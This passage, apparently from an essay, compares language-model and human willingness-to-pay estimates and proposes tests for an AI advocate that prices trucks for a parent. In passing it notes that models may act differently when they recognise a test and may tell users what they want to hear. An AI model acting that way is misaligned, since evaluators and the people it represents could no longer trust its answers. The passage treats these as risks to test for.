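|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original survey | 316 | 165 | 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,155 | 462 | 1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,623 | 925 | 2,066 |
| GPT-4o | over 3,000 | 936 | 2,524 |
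| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no estimate | 677 | no estimate |

Across all nine combinations, Sonnet 5's prices averaged about four times the human means, and Terra's about six times. Their prices also rose too fast with income. When a household earned 10 per cent more, the models' prices for it rose by 10 to 22 per cent, whereas people's prices usually rise by much less than 10 per cent.

For all three plans, people would pay slightly less on average for the whole region than for their own watershed. The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the comparison with the models is approximate because people's own watersheds varied in size. Still, the averages show no sign that people would pay more for a region 25 times as large. The newest models passed a test that the people they might represent did not clearly pass. That consistency is welcome in an adviser, but an advocate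 that is more consistent than the person it represents may no longer reflect her actual preferences.

The form of the question also mattered a great deal. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models for the highest tax a household earning $100,000 should pay. Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it later voted yes to a $3,000 tax for a poorer household. When the models could reason before naming a figure, Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high.

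Alexander and Kling list several limits. They tested one survey about one good, and many comparisons passed by default because prices went above the top tax of $3,000. With only ten votes per question, chance could have strongly affected the results. The first round was exploratory, and the companies could have changed the two newest models in the week between rounds. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", so a tendency to pick the second option might explain why some models voted yes at every price. The models may also have learned from economics texts which answers would pass the tests.

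Some parts of the framework remain untested on models. Economists worry that people answer differently when they think a survey has no consequences, and AI researchers similarly worry that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Survey formats can reward untruthful answers, and a conversation can lead a model to tell users what they want to hear. A model also never pays the tax, so nobody can compare its vote with its spending. A tester can instead ask an advocate for the parent's price and then check which trucks it lets in.

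### Tests for the parent's advocate

A tester can find the source of a failure by testing the model and the parent's answers separately. He can save a record of everything the parent said and give it to the model several times, changing only details that shouldn't matter. If the price changes, the fault is in the model. He can then ask the parent new questions and compare her answers directly, without having a model interpret them. If those answers conflict, the problem is in her preferences or the questions.

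| Test | What a failure shows if it is in her answers | What it shows if it is only in the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again after three months | Her life has changed, or she has no settled price | The model is unstable, or a new version reads her differently |
| Describe the same deal in reverse | The wording sways her | The model favours one wording |
| Start with $5 or $20 at random | The first figure influences her | The model copies figures it has seen |
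| Double the number of trucks | She is expressing an attitude, or the second truck adds little harm | The model ignores quantity |
| Price two trucks separately and together | Her price depends on how the deal is divided | The model forgets earlier trucks or payments |
| Make a few real offers | Her stated price was careless or included a margin | The model misread accurate answers |
| Let her contest the price | She has changed her mind, or dislikes what her answers imply | The model has misrepresented her |

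The tester has to keep the deal the same when reversing its description. "Take $10 and let the truck in" and "turn down $10 and keep the truck out" offer the same choice, so her answers should match. Asking what she would pay to stop the truck is a different question, because her willingness to accept (WTA) and her WTP can differ for good reasons. The tester can check the model by swapping the order of the options, which Alexander and Kling plan to do next.

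He could check whether the first offer influences the model by making two copies of her record. He would add a note to one copy that the company has offered $5, and a note to the other that it has offered $20. Neither note contains information about her, so the model's estimate should be the same for both copies.

Before doubling the number of trucks, he should ask her in words how much worse the second one would be. Her price should rise noticeably if she says it would wake her son again, but it may hardly rise if both trucks come within a minute. Writing down the prediction first, as Alexander and Kling did, prevents anyone from explaining away an awkward result.

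Even for ordinary food, the prices people give for separate items often don't add up to their price for the package, so a mismatch doesn't make the parent's price for one truck useless. But her advocate shouldn't use that price to work out the price of a package, or use a package price to work out the price of one truck.

Real offers give the strongest evidence. Suppose the advocate estimates a person's reservation price at $12 and the noise in her answers, s, at $2. Under the random utility model, she should accept $9 18 per cent of the time. If she accepts it on eight of ten occasions, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of eight or more acceptances would be about one in 26,000. If she had told the advocate she would refuse $9, she may have been haggling or may have misjudged how she would feel. If she had said she would accept it, the error came from the model.

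But ten small sales are weak evidence of her price for a year of deliveries. Her son would also breathe the fumes from every test truck, so the tester might start with a noise that only she would hear.

She can usefully contest the price only if she can see what it means. "Your price is $12" is harder to judge than "I would have turned away 14 trucks last month that offered $10," which describes decisions she can object to. If she doesn't object, that is only weak evidence that the price is right, since people in Anthropic's market barely noticed when they had a worse agent. The tester could show her two price lists, one based on her answers and one based on another parent's. If she would happily sign either, her approval is little evidence that her own list is right.

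### A consistent price can still be wrong

An advocate could pass most consistency tests even if the prices it learned were as orderly and arbitrary as those in the noise experiments. Suppose the parent's true prices are $8 for one truck, $9 for a second after the first has come and been paid for, and $17 for both. If an early figure raises all three by 50%, they become $12, $13.50 and $25.50. The prices still rise with the number of trucks, and the first two still add up to the third.

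Alexander and Kling point out that a model could also pass by following a rule of thumb. For instance, it could value cleaner water at 2 per cent of a household's income and halve that for a distant watershed. A household earning $75,000 would get prices of $1,500 and $750. Such a model would respond correctly to cost, distance and income while using only the household's income and location. An advocate might price trucks from the parent's income in the same way. The tester could detect this by replacing the parent's answers with those of a parent whose son has no asthma. If the price stays the same, the advocate isn't using the answers.

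A model can even turn inconsistent answers into a consistent price. Suppose the parent accepts $8 or more when the conversation starts with a low figure, but only $20 or more when it starts with a high one. The advocate ignores how each conversation started and fits the usual curve to all her answers:

| Offer | After a low start | After a high start | Actual share of yeses | Share on the fitted curve |
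|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | No | No | 0% | 12% |
| $8 | Yes | No | 50% | 27% |
| $12 | Yes | No | 50% | 50% |
| $16 | Yes | No | 50% | 73% |
| $20 | Yes | Yes | 100% | 88% |

The curve rises smoothly with the offer and gives her a price of $12. But her answer between $8 and $16 depended entirely on how the conversation began, so nothing she said singles out $12. The curve makes it look as if she has a settled price and answers a little erratically.

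The tester will see the conflict if he compares her answers to the same offer after different openings, but the curve alone doesn't show it. He therefore has to test her raw answers as well as the model's output, and he shouldn't accept a pass on the output alone.

A learned price can be tested only if the advocate keeps the raw answers, along with the exact wording and date of each question. If a language model condenses each conversation into a note such as "wants about $12 per truck" and later reads only its notes, it loses any evidence that it made up the $12 itself.
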